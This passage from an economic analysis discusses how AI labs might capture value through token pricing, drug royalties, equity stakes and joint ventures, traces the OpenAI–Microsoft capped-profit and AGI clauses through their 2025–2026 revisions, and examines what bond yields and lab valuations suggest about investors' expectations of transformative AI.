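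Friar also claims in her post that customers' spending on API access "grows in direct proportion to outcomes delivered". But under token pricing, spending grows with the number of tokens, whether the outcome is a new drug or a failed experiment. If spending did track outcomes, OpenAI would have much less need for the new arrangements she proposes.

Some users took Friar's post to mean that OpenAI would claim part of whatever they discovered with ChatGPT. OpenAI's Kevin Weil denied this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*, he said Friar meant special agreements with large organisations that had expressed interest. He added that OpenAI wasn't making such agreements yet and that they would not affect individual users.

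On February 3, Sam Altman said OpenAI might cover a drug company's costs of using its models and "get some royalty" from the discoveries, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery* (2026). He said OpenAI had no such partnerships at the time.

The next day Albergotti (2026), in *Why OpenAI's drug royalties proposal won't work*, objected that the expense of testing drugs in people holds medicine back, not the difficulty of finding candidates. AI-designed drugs do better than others in early safety trials, he writes, but are no more likely to win approval. He compares the plan to giving Stephen King free Microsoft Word in return for royalties on his next book.

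If Albergotti is right, AI adds little to the chance of an approved drug. In the worked case, raising that chance by 0.01 percentage points is worth $1 million, which just covers the lab's cost and leaves nothing to share. But his argument could weaken as AI improves, and few AI-designed drugs have gone far enough in trials for a firm comparison. The Word analogy also fails for a model that proposes the molecule, because it assumes that the tool, like Word, contributes almost nothing to the result.

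A bigger obstacle may be that OpenAI sells access to its model to anyone at a standard price. A drug company that can pay $2 million for the tokens a search needs has no reason to accept a royalty with an expected cost of $20 million. To get a royalty, the lab has to offer something the company can't buy at the standard price, such as a specialised model, expert staff or money.

Altman thinks scientific discovery with AI will require so much capital that OpenAI might see itself as an investor in some cases, according to Albergotti. Suppose a search costs $20 million and has a 1% chance of finding a drug worth $10 billion. Its expected value is $100 million, but a biotech startup with only $5 million can't afford it. If the lab pays for the search, a 20% royalty would cover its cost on average, and a 60% royalty would split the expected net gain evenly. The startup would probably look for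 other investors before accepting 60%, but a royalty would allow the search to happen without the startup paying $20 million up front.

In April OpenAI announced a partnership with Novo Nordisk, the maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy. The Daily Upside asked whether OpenAI would receive a share of drug sales, but neither company answered (*OpenAI Teams with Novo Nordisk to Speed Prescription Drug Development*). Peterson, who collected 61 public documents on the labs' finances and business plans up to October 2026, lists no royalty with published terms for OpenAI or Anthropic. He didn't specifically look for routine partnership agreements, so he may have missed a royalty in one of them. He also found no public terms entitling OpenAI to a share of the Ginkgo product that came out of GPT-5's protein experiments.

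XtalPi, an AI company outside the leading labs, has published more. It uses AI and robots for drug and materials research, and in 2024 it announced a five-year agreement with the energy group GCL, from which it expected more than $135 million in research fees, according to Peterson. Because those fees pay for doing research, the figure doesn't show how two companies would split the gain from an enormous discovery.

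### Tokens, royalties, shares and joint ventures

The usual ways to pay for AI divide the risk differently and require the parties to measure different things.

| Arrangement | Who loses if the search fails | What they must measure | Who gains if the drug is worth $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | The customer, who has paid for the work | Tokens used | The customer keeps nearly everything |
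| Royalty with no upfront fee | The lab, though the customer still pays for any trials | The drug's sales or profit, and whether the AI contributed | The lab gets an agreed share |
| Shares in the customer | The lab and the other owners | The company's value when the lab buys in | Owners gain in proportion to their shares |
| Joint venture | Both, according to what they put in | Each side's contributions, and which discoveries belong to the venture | Both, as agreed |

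The great advantage of charging by the token is that nobody needs to negotiate. Amodei expects API access to last longer than many predict because new abilities keep making new uses possible. He imagines a thousand people experimenting with a new model, a hundred of them starting companies, and ten of those companies becoming big successes. If each person needed a custom contract with $100,000 in legal fees, the contracts would cost $100 million before anyone knew which experiments would work.

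Token pricing can also reduce a lab's revenue when the lab makes its model more efficient. If a new version solves the same problem with half the tokens, the customer's bill halves unless the lab raises its rate. Peterson cites data from Vercel, a cloud platform, showing that OpenAI's token volume there nearly doubled between June and July 2026, while the value of those tokens at published prices rose about 15%. Cheaper models probably explain part of this gap. Under a royalty, the lab would keep everything it saves by making the search cheaper.

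A lab can bear the risk of royalties better than a small customer can. A lab with 500 searches for different drugs, each with an independent 1% chance of success, would have less than a 1% chance of finding nothing. But the searches may not be independent, because they all use the same lab's models. If drugs from those models tend to fail in trials for the same reason, the royalties could all be worthless.

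The parties also have to decide what the royalty applies to. A drug company can reduce its reported profit by charging more of its general costs to the drug, so a lab might prefer a share of sales, which are easier to check. But a royalty on sales can stop the company from developing a worthwhile drug. If finishing the drug costs $6 billion and it will bring in $7 billion, the company makes $1 billion. A 20% royalty on sales takes $1.4 billion, leaving the company with a loss of $400 million, so it will drop the drug unless the lab agrees to take less.

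Establishing that a particular model's contribution merits a royalty may be even harder. A scientist might ask three labs' models for ideas, combine one suggestion from each and add an idea of her own. If her company has promised each lab 20% of the profit from any discovery its model helped with, the company owes 60% in total. Such contracts give a company a reason to use only one model, even when a second would improve its chances of making a discovery.

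If the lab is paid in shares, the two sides don't have to decide which model deserves the credit, because the lab gets part of the company's profit whether or not its AI produced the discovery. But they do have to agree on what the company is worth when the lab gets its shares, which depends on how much the AI will help. A large drug company would also be reluctant to give up part of its existing business to pay for advice on a single molecule.

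Labs have so far announced stakes mostly in companies that install AI or use it in their services. Peterson describes OpenAI's stake, of undisclosed size, in Thrive Holdings, which owns accounting and IT businesses. Anthropic reportedly took a minority stake in a services company and committed about $300 million to it. OpenAI also has majority control of its Deployment Company, which helps customers adopt AI. Peterson cites Axios' reporting that the Deployment Company's outside investors have a guaranteed minimum return of 17.5% and capped profits. OpenAI therefore bears more of the risk and would keep more of the gain if the business does very well.

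A joint venture can keep a project separate from the rest of each company's business. OpenAI and SoftBank planned one to sell AI to Japanese firms, each owning half. But equal ownership can create a new hold-up problem if each owner can block decisions, because either can then refuse to approve a valuable project until it gets a larger share. Hart and Moore concluded from their model that it is usually better not to give several parties a veto over the same asset.

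Some customers avoid sharing ownership by developing the AI themselves. The robotics company Figure stopped working with OpenAI in 2025 and built its own models. Peterson suggests that Figure needed an AI it could keep adapting to its robots, while Ginkgo could use GPT-5 in a clearly defined laboratory workflow. A lab's claim to a large share is weaker when the customer can realistically do without the lab.

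A very large gain would test all these agreements. Suppose a company agrees to a 5% royalty and then makes $1 trillion from a discovery. It owes the lab $50 billion, so it could spend $1 billion on lawyers to argue that the AI contributed nothing, and expect to gain if this improved its chances of winning by more than two percentage points. A lab that sold tokens would have received perhaps a few million dollars for its part in the discovery, so it would have good reason to keep its next model private and use it to look for such discoveries itself.

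A cap on the royalty, like the one on the revenue OpenAI shares with Microsoft, would reduce the customer's incentive to fight. With a cap of $1 billion, the lab would still get its full $500 million from a $10 billion drug, but only $1 billion from the $1 trillion discovery. The lab would probably ask for a higher percentage or an upfront payment in return. How much more it asked for would depend on how likely it thought the enormous gain was, which neither side could estimate.

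## Contracts that tried to provide for the arrival of AGI

In 2019 OpenAI made two agreements that tried to settle who would benefit if it built AGI. One capped what its investors could earn, and the other excluded AGI from the technology OpenAI licensed to Microsoft, which became its largest investor. OpenAI had replaced both agreements by the end of April 2026, before it had declared AGI or made an annual profit.

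### Capped profits

An investor who put $10 million into OpenAI's first funding round could get back at most $1 billion, or 100 times the investment. Any return above that belonged to the nonprofit that controlled the company. OpenAI negotiated each investor's cap in advance and expected to offer lower multiples in later rounds, as it made progress.

OpenAI needed billions of dollars for computers and staff, but it expected AGI to have as broad an impact as the computer. It thought that if it succeeded, it would generate "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and employees, whose returns were capped. If the caps came to $100 billion in total and the company earned $10 trillion, for example, the nonprofit would get 99% of the money.

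A cap that high matters only if the company is extraordinarily successful. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, wrote in a July 2019 email that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies, so she doubted it was "terribly constraining" or "terribly altruistic". GeekWire found the email among the court documents in Elon Musk's lawsuit. Hood expected Microsoft to make far more from selling cloud computing to OpenAI than from its capped return.

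Microsoft wasn't in the first round, according to Fortune (2019), and its own cap was much lower. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes planning documents from early 2023 that targeted a $92 billion return on investments of about $13 billion, or roughly seven times the money invested. But GeekWire reported from the trial that a footnote in a memo to Microsoft's board showed the amount rising by 20% a year from 2025. If the increases continued and Microsoft took no money out, the limit would reach about $570 billion after ten increases and $3.5 trillion after twenty.

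### From caps to ordinary shares

In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped claims with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion at a $500 billion valuation. The foundation also gets more shares if the company reaches a valuation milestone, according to *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025). In return, it gave up its claim to everything above the caps.

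Whether this was a good exchange for the nonprofit depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. Suppose the caps would have totalled $500 billion, and ignore the extra shares.

| Total paid to all owners | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | nothing | $78 billion |
| $1 trillion | $500 billion | $260 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.5 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

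With these numbers, the nonprofit does better with shares if the total is below about $676 billion and worse if it is above. The old structure gave it most of the money in the case OpenAI was founded to prepare for. The new one gives it something valuable now, which Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, calls "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives".

OpenAI also needed the change to raise money. A funding round led by SoftBank depended on completing the restructuring by the end of the year. Microsoft had an effective veto over major decisions, including the restructuring, because its first $1 billion had made up 85% of the partners' contributions.

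The two companies then had to decide what fraction of OpenAI a capped claim was worth. Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion. A low valuation favoured Microsoft, because a claim worth $80 billion, for example, would be 45% of a $177 billion company but only 23% of a $353 billion one. The companies settled on 32.5%, which new investment diluted to 27%. The investors in the new round valued OpenAI at $500 billion, far more than either bank had.

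Microsoft's 27% stake was worth about $135 billion. One 20% increase would have raised its old cap to only about $110 billion, so on paper the cap had just begun to cost Microsoft money when the companies removed it.

### The windfall clause

*The Windfall Clause*, a 2020 paper by Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon and colleagues, proposed a broader promise. An AI company would commit early to donating a large part of any profits so big that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could explain them. The paper suggested measuring profits against world output. A company might owe nothing until its annual profit passed 1% of that output, now more than $1 trillion, and then donate a rising share of the excess.

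OpenAI's cap limited what each investor could receive, whereas a windfall clause would apply to the company's total profit. Neither requires anyone to decide whether a system is AGI. But a company can avoid reporting a profit by spending its income on more computers, as labs already do, so it might donate nothing under a windfall clause for years after AI had transformed the economy.

The main argument for signing a windfall clause early is that the promise is cheap while a windfall is still unlikely. A 0.1% chance of owing $1 trillion costs a company $1 billion on average. If the chance rises to 50%, the same promise costs $500 billion, and shareholders have a strong reason to try to escape it. A windfall clause would therefore have to be much harder to renegotiate than OpenAI's cap was. No leading lab seems to have adopted one.

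### What Microsoft would lose

When Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in July 2019, OpenAI (2019) said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The contract let OpenAI's board decide when the company had reached AGI, a provision meant to keep a technology that might change the world from belonging to a single profit-driven company.

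OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The announcement of Microsoft's investment instead described a system that could master more fields than any one person, each to the level of a world expert. An AI could fit the second description but not the first if it were a world expert in ten sciences but unable to do most people's jobs.

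The contract was confidential, and accounts differ on what Microsoft would have lost. Piedmont Exedra (2026), which covered the trial, reported that Microsoft's early agreements gave it no interest in technology developed after AGI. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* says Microsoft could have kept using existing models but risked losing later ones. A source cited in The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* said instead that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI.

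When Microsoft invested another $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023, the companies added a test for "sufficient AGI". Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that its AI could generate the maximum profits owed to its investors. The AI didn't have to earn the money first, but Microsoft had to approve the board's method, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*. The Information put those maximum profits at about $100 billion, in a report quoted in Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026).

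This makes some sense as a term in an investment contract, though people mocked it as a definition of AGI. Microsoft had taken a risk, and it would keep its exclusive rights until OpenAI could afford to pay it in full.

The problem with this test is that profit depends on much more than what an AI can do. Apple makes around $100 billion a year mainly by selling phones, while if three labs built AGI at the same time and competed on price, perhaps none of them would ever make $100 billion from it. The test also required a forecast of future profits, which is what the two sides were least likely to agree on. And if the threshold followed Microsoft's maximum return, it would have risen by 20% a year, so the contract's definition of AGI would have become harder to meet each year.

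### Disagreement about AGI

By 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested that AGI was in sight, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed such talk as hype and said the real test would be world economic growth of 10% a year. Growth can be measured, but only after the fact, and it would depend on how quickly others put the AI to use, so AGI could exist for years before growth reached 10%.

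OpenAI executives had a much earlier date in mind. According to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Futurism, they discussed declaring AGI by releasing a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Some Microsoft executives considered the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable" from the start, but Microsoft accepted it in 2019 because it was so far behind in AI.

OpenAI's gain from declaring AGI would also grow with its revenue. It was paying Microsoft a reported 20% of its revenue, and under the terms announced in October 2025, these payments would last until AGI. A declaration would save OpenAI $6 billion a year if its annual revenue were $30 billion, and $200 billion a year if it were $1 trillion.

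Suppose four years of payments remained and OpenAI thought a doubtful declaration of AGI had a 5% chance of surviving a legal challenge. Making the declaration would be worth $1.2 billion on average at the lower revenue and $40 billion at the higher. Microsoft would have as much to lose, so it would have reason to fight the declaration even if it privately agreed that AGI had arrived.

Declaring AGI would have hurt OpenAI too. The company relied on Microsoft's computers and needed its approval to restructure, which may help explain why it never made a declaration. Microsoft was just as dependent on OpenAI. Nadella testified that Microsoft couldn't build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so it had taken a "massive dependency" on OpenAI. The contract also reportedly barred Microsoft from building its own AGI until 2030. If OpenAI had cut it off, Microsoft would have had no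 comparable model of its own.

This left both companies exposed to hold-up. In 2025 Microsoft withheld its approval of the restructuring while it pressed OpenAI to drop the clause, and OpenAI refused. The companies considered changing the clause's trigger from AGI to artificial superintelligence. That would have postponed the dispute, but superintelligence is no easier to verify, and even more money would probably be at stake by the time it arrived.

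### A panel of experts

In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft had worried OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely. The panel could reject a premature declaration, but under the published terms it would consider the question only after OpenAI had declared AGI.

The new agreement also made Microsoft's rights depend less on whether AGI had arrived. OpenAI (2025) said that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last through 2032 and include models built after AGI. Microsoft could also now pursue AGI alone or with others. Verification of AGI would still end the revenue share, Microsoft's exclusive rights, and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, although that access would expire in 2030 anyway.

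The research category included models that OpenAI intended only for internal deployment. After AGI, OpenAI would have had to share with Microsoft the models it sold but could have withheld its internal ones. If the best AI is worth more to its maker than to customers, this distinction matters most. It would also have given OpenAI a reason to label its most valuable model as internal.

The companies didn't disclose who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or how the contract defined AGI, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*. Independent experts can settle a vague question, as arbitrators often do. But if OpenAI's revenue reached $1 trillion, the panel's decision would be worth $200 billion a year to one company or the other, so both would have a strong interest in who sat on it.

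On February 27, 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. In a joint statement with Microsoft that day, OpenAI (2026) said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had arrived were unchanged.

Amazon's investment may also have had an AGI clause. Two days earlier, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) had relayed a report that $35 billion of the money would depend on OpenAI reaching an AGI milestone or going public. GeekWire examined the signed agreement and found a milestone that would force Amazon to invest within five business days, but Amazon had redacted what the milestone was. Altman said that OpenAI was not making new deals "that stop when AGI gets reached", which would be consistent with a deal in which AGI triggers a payment.

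Amazon has since invested the full $50 billion, according to a July Financial Times report cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. We can't infer from this whether OpenAI reached the secret milestone, because Amazon could invest the rest whenever it wanted.

### A fixed date and a cap

The agreement with Microsoft changed again on April 27. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap. Willison concluded from this phrase that the AGI clause was no longer in effect. Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a share of the revenue it earned from selling OpenAI's models.

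A source told CNBC that the rate was still 20%, according to Quartz (2026), and The Information reported that the cap was $38 billion, though Reuters couldn't verify this. If those figures are right and the cap counts only payments after the amendment, OpenAI will reach it after $190 billion in revenue. With revenue of $30 billion a year, OpenAI would pay $30 billion over five years, so the payments would reach their end date before the cap. With revenue of $1 trillion a year, OpenAI would reach the cap in about ten weeks.

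The companies had by then tried most of the obvious ways to limit payments that might become enormous.

| Device | What the parties have to establish | What changes if AI becomes enormously valuable |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on an investor's return | How much the investor has received | The investor gains more from getting the cap removed |
| AGI, declared by one party | Whether AGI exists | That party gains more from declaring it |
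| AGI, verified by a panel | Whether the experts think AGI exists | Both parties gain more from influencing the experts |
| Fixed date | The date | Payments keep growing until the date |
| Fixed date with a total cap | The date and the amount paid | Payments end early, at a known total |

A fixed date is crude because it doesn't depend on whether Microsoft has earned a fair return or whether the technology has become too important for one company to control. The original AGI clause at least tried to address the second concern. But either company can check a date and a running total without having to define intelligence, and neither can bring the date forward by making an announcement.

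The amendment is poor evidence that the companies stopped believing in AGI or decided that it would be worth less than they had thought. They could have dropped the clause because they expected AGI soon. A clause about a distant event is easy to ignore, as people at the companies reportedly did in 2019, when "everyone laughed at" it, but it becomes urgent when one side thinks the event is close.

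OpenAI and Microsoft also had more ordinary reasons to renegotiate. The immediate reason was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft thought might break their contract, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. A known limit on payments to Microsoft would also make OpenAI easier to sell to investors when it went public. An analyst quoted in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) saw the deal partly as an admission that neither company was clearly in the lead any more, which would make exclusive rights to OpenAI's models less valuable.

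Microsoft could still make an extreme gain, because it limited its revenue share but kept its equity, which has had no cap on returns since 2025. If OpenAI became worth $10 trillion, a 27% stake would be worth $2.7 trillion before any dilution, or about 70 times the reported cap on the revenue share. Microsoft could receive that gain without anyone declaring AGI, but only if OpenAI's profits reached its shareholders and money was still worth having.

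## What financial prices say about the value of advanced AI

If people expected AI to make everyone rich or kill everyone, they would have little reason to save. Someone who expected to be ten times richer in 2040 would want to spend some of that money now, and someone who expected to be dead by then would have no use for savings. Borrowers would have to offer very high interest rates to attract lenders. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) therefore propose, in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, using long-term interest rates to infer whether investors expect transformative AI.

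They prefer interest rates to share prices because share prices are harder to interpret. Explosive growth could raise companies' profits, but it would also raise interest rates, which make future profits worth less today. A risk of extinction would lower share prices too.

### Interest rates under explosive growth

The argument concerns the real interest rate, which is the rate after subtracting inflation. In the simplest model it is

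r = ρ + m + θg,

where ρ measures impatience, m is the yearly risk of extinction and g is the yearly growth of consumption. The weight θ measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, like Jones's γ, and equals 1 for logarithmic utility. (Chow and colleagues include m in ρ and write θ as 1/σ.) With ρ at 1%, the formula gives these rates.

| What people expect | Real rate if θ = 1 | Real rate if θ = 2 |
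|---|---|---|
| 2% growth, no extinction risk | 3% | 5% |
| 30% growth, no extinction risk | 31% | 61% |
| 2% growth, 10% yearly extinction risk | 13% | 15% |

At 3%, a promise of $100 in ten years is worth about $74 today. At 31%, it is worth less than $7.

Chow and colleagues checked the link between growth and interest rates using inflation-linked bonds and long-run economic forecasts for 89 countries. Real rates tended to be higher where forecasters expected faster growth. But nobody has observed how rates behave when people expect 30% growth, so the 31% figure relies on theory.

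When Chow and colleagues first made the argument in a forum post, real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or markets were badly wrong. Rates are still far below 31%. The yield on ten-year US government bonds was 5.02% on December 4, 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). If investors expect inflation of 2.5%, the real rate is about 2.5%.

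This is strong evidence that investors aren't confident of explosive growth in the next ten years, but much weaker evidence about whether they give it a small chance. With θ at 1, the 30-year rate should be about 21% if investors are certain that growth will be 2% for ten years and then 30% for twenty. If they give this path a 10% chance and otherwise expect 2% growth throughout, the rate should be 3.4%, compared with 3% if they rule it out. A 50% chance would raise it only to 5.4%.

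Bond prices reveal little about how extreme an outcome investors have in mind, because a bond can't lose more than its whole value. A promise of $100 in 30 years is worth $41 today under ordinary growth and 34 cents under explosive growth, so a 10% chance of explosive growth lowers the price to about $37. Replacing explosive growth with infinite riches or certain extinction would remove only the last 34 cents of the bond's value in that outcome.

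Uncertainty about growth can also offset the rise in interest rates that an expected boom would cause, because people save more when they fear a bad outcome. In one version of the model, uncertainty lowers the rate by θ²/2 times the variance of growth. With θ at 2, raising the standard deviation of yearly growth from 2% to 10% lowers the rate by 1.9 percentage points, which nearly cancels the effect of one extra percentage point of expected growth.

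The formula also assumes that extra money matters less to people as they get richer. This might not be true if AI kept inventing new things worth buying, such as treatments that extend life. Expected growth would then have little effect on interest rates, although a risk of extinction would still raise them.

### What happens to bonds when new models come out

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines whether bond investors react to AI news. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates from November 2022 to December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. It measures how US government bond yields changed around these dates, using both ordinary Treasury bonds and TIPS, whose payments rise with inflation.

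Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and were still lower six weeks after a model's release. The fall usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the model.

Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same years to see how often chance would produce such a fall. After correcting for testing many bonds at once, they found a p-value of 0.039 using 15 trading days on either side of a release, but 0.132 using 30. The result is suggestive but depends on the choice of window.

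They then divided the releases by how forecasts changed on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. The median forecast date for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases, and yields fell clearly. It moved later around the other 13, and yields showed no clear change.

If good news about AI makes extreme outcomes more likely, yields moved in the opposite direction from what Chow and colleagues' argument would suggest. In a simple model with θ = 2, the yield change for the average release corresponds to a fall of 0.049 percentage points in expected annual consumption growth, or of 0.098 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. Over 30 releases, that would add up to 1.47 points for growth or 2.93 points for the chance of an extreme outcome. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that these numbers may seem surprisingly large and discuss several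 other explanations.

One possible explanation for the fall in yields is that AI will enrich shareholders, while people who rely on wages and safe bonds expect to earn less and so save more. Another is that the winners will be rich people who save much of what they gain. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Lustig and Paron question whether the fall in yields is bad news about growth. As Andrews and Farboodi describe it, that paper's alternative explanation is that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. But the price of insurance against a US default mostly didn't move around the AI model releases, which counts against this explanation.

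*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) repeated an earlier version of the study with 24 closed models and 23 open-weight ones. Long-term yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the closed releases and rose by about as much around the open ones. For all 47 together, the effect was close to zero.

This counts against the idea that investors are simply reacting to better AI, because both kinds of release advance similar technology. Investors may care about who gets the gains, and open models could spread them more widely. The release dates may also have coincided with other news. Björkegren points out that the earlier estimates implied that the releases of 2023 and 2024 had together lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points, a large drop given an average yield of about 4.25%.

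### Bets that pay when money matters less

A trader may expect an extreme outcome and still have little reason to bet on it. Nobody can collect on a bet after human extinction. If AI makes everyone so rich that they run out of things to want, the trader won't need the winnings.

Suppose investors see a 1% chance that OpenAI will be worth $85.2 trillion, and ignore ordinary discounting. If an extra dollar would be as useful to them then as now, the chance is worth $852 billion. If they would be ten times richer in that future, logarithmic utility makes an extra dollar worth a tenth as much, so the chance is worth $85.2 billion. With θ at 2, an extra dollar is worth a hundredth as much, and the chance is worth $8.5 billion. A low share price could therefore mean that investors think an enormous success is unlikely, or that they expect to be too rich to care much about the profits.

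Andrews and Farboodi used pairs of bonds to check whether outcomes in which money is worthless could explain their results. An ordinary Treasury bond and an inflation-protected one (TIPS) that pay on the same date would both be worthless after extinction, or in a world where nobody lacked anything. A change in the chance of such outcomes should therefore change both prices by the same percentage and leave their ratio unchanged. But the ratio changed around AI model releases for bonds of nine years or longer, though the evidence was only marginally significant. Something else must have changed too, such as expected inflation.

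These explanations don't apply to growth that would make people much richer but leave them wanting more. If consumption grew by 10% a year for ten years, people would consume 2.6 times as much as today. With logarithmic utility, an extra dollar would still be worth 39% as much as it is now, and the real interest rate should be 11%.

A trader who foresaw this while the rate was 3% could borrow a ten-year bond that promised $100 and sell it for $74. Once other investors agreed, perhaps years before anyone was rich, the trader could buy it back for about $35 and keep the difference. A trader who was right too early might run out of money first, but if many large investors were confident of 10% growth, interest rates should reflect it. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin was still discussing why interest rates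 didn't reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations.

### The revenue behind $1.8 trillion

Share prices depend on how much of AI's value companies can keep as profit. Peterson calculated how much revenue would justify the valuations of OpenAI ($852 billion) and Anthropic ($965 billion). He assumed that revenue would grow at a steady rate for ten years, starting from $24 billion a year at OpenAI and $47 billion at Anthropic. He also assumed that the share of revenue left over as cash would rise from −10% to a mature margin, and that after year ten the cash would grow by 2% a year forever.

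The results depend on that margin and on the discount rate, which is the yearly return investors require.

| | 15% discount rate, 25% margin | 10% discount rate, 40% margin |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue in year ten | $1.32 trillion | $347 billion |
| Anthropic's revenue in year ten | $1.47 trillion | $386 billion |
| Combined | $2.79 trillion | $733 billion |
| Yearly growth needed at OpenAI | 49% | 31% |
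| Yearly growth needed at Anthropic | 41% | 23% |

The discount rate affects the combined figure more than the margin does. Lowering the discount rate from 15% to 10% reduces the figure to $1.21 trillion. Raising the margin from 25% to 40% instead reduces it only to $1.68 trillion.

At the 15% rate, about three quarters of the value comes from cash that the companies would receive after year ten. OpenAI's $1.32 trillion of revenue in year ten would leave $330 billion in cash. If that cash grew by 2% a year, all the later cash would be worth $2.59 trillion in year ten, or about $640 billion today, which is 75% of the valuation. If investors counted only half of this later value, the companies would need about 63% more revenue in year ten to justify the same prices.

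Customers would also have to spend a great deal on AI. If they spent $5 trillion on AI software and services in 2036, the two companies would need 56% of that spending in the harder case and 15% in the easier one. If customers spent only $2 trillion, the companies could reach the harder case only with other income, such as royalties on drugs.

OpenAI reportedly expects to spend $278 billion more than it takes in from 2026 to 2030. Including these losses raises the revenue it needs in year ten from $1.32 trillion to $1.63 trillion.

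Peterson doesn't claim to know which of these cases investors believed in, if any. A valuation of $852 billion could reflect near certainty that OpenAI will become a very profitable software company, or a small chance that it will become something much bigger. The figure may also overstate the company's value, because it applies the price of the newest shares to all shares, and the newest can carry protections that the others lack.

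If investors had been confident that OpenAI would earn $10 trillion a year in cash by year ten, growing by 2% a year after that, and that money would still matter to them, they should have been eager to pay far more than $852 billion. At a 15% discount rate, those earnings would make the company worth about $19 trillion today. The valuation counts against that belief, but investors could consistently believe that AI will be worth $10 trillion a year to its users while competition leaves OpenAI with only a small part of it.

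A finite valuation of an AI lab is no evidence against advanced AI having infinite value, because investors' budgets are finite. We can also infer little from it about whether the lab would sell its best models, because shareholders would profit whether the lab sold tokens or used its models to trade or discover drugs.

### The share falls of late 2026

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that on November 5 the S&P 500 dropped 4.4% and the Nasdaq entered a correction, a fall of at least 10% from its recent peak. Investors worried that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data-centre construction, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). They also had doubts about financing and the returns on AI spending. UBS estimated that construction pauses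 could put at risk about 30% of the data-centre capacity the United States was expected to add in 2028.

Such a fall can happen even if investors still think AI is as useful as before. Fewer data centres would hurt companies that sell chips, but a shortage of computing could let labs charge more for each token. Share prices are also very sensitive to the return investors require. In Peterson's harder case, raising the discount rate from 15% to 16% cuts the value of the cash OpenAI earns after year ten by 15%, from $640 billion to $545 billion, even if the amount it earns stays the same.

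The Nasdaq lost 2.4% and Nvidia lost 7.8% on December 4, but higher interest rates can't explain the fall, because government bond yields also fell that day. Xinhua reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its target for the quarter. Nvidia was also late with its quarterly report and had disclosed serious weaknesses in its financial controls, according to 每日经济新闻's *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售！* (2026).

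OpenAI's revenue has doubled from the $24 billion Peterson used in his calculation, but he found that doubling the starting figures reduces the revenue needed in year ten by only 2–3%. In the harder case, OpenAI's revenue would still have to grow by nearly 40% a year for ten years, so two months without growth are a bad sign, although two months is a short period.

Investors were much more optimistic about Anthropic. It went public in November at $83 a share and closed its first day of trading at $97.17, which made the company worth about $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). By interpolation between Peterson's results, Anthropic alone would need about $2.7 trillion of revenue in year ten to justify this valuation in the harder case, and about $715 billion in the easier one. On December 4, when an index of chip makers fell 6.4%,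 Anthropic's shares rose more than 4% to a new high, so at least some of that day's trading was about which companies would profit from AI, not only how much AI would be worth.
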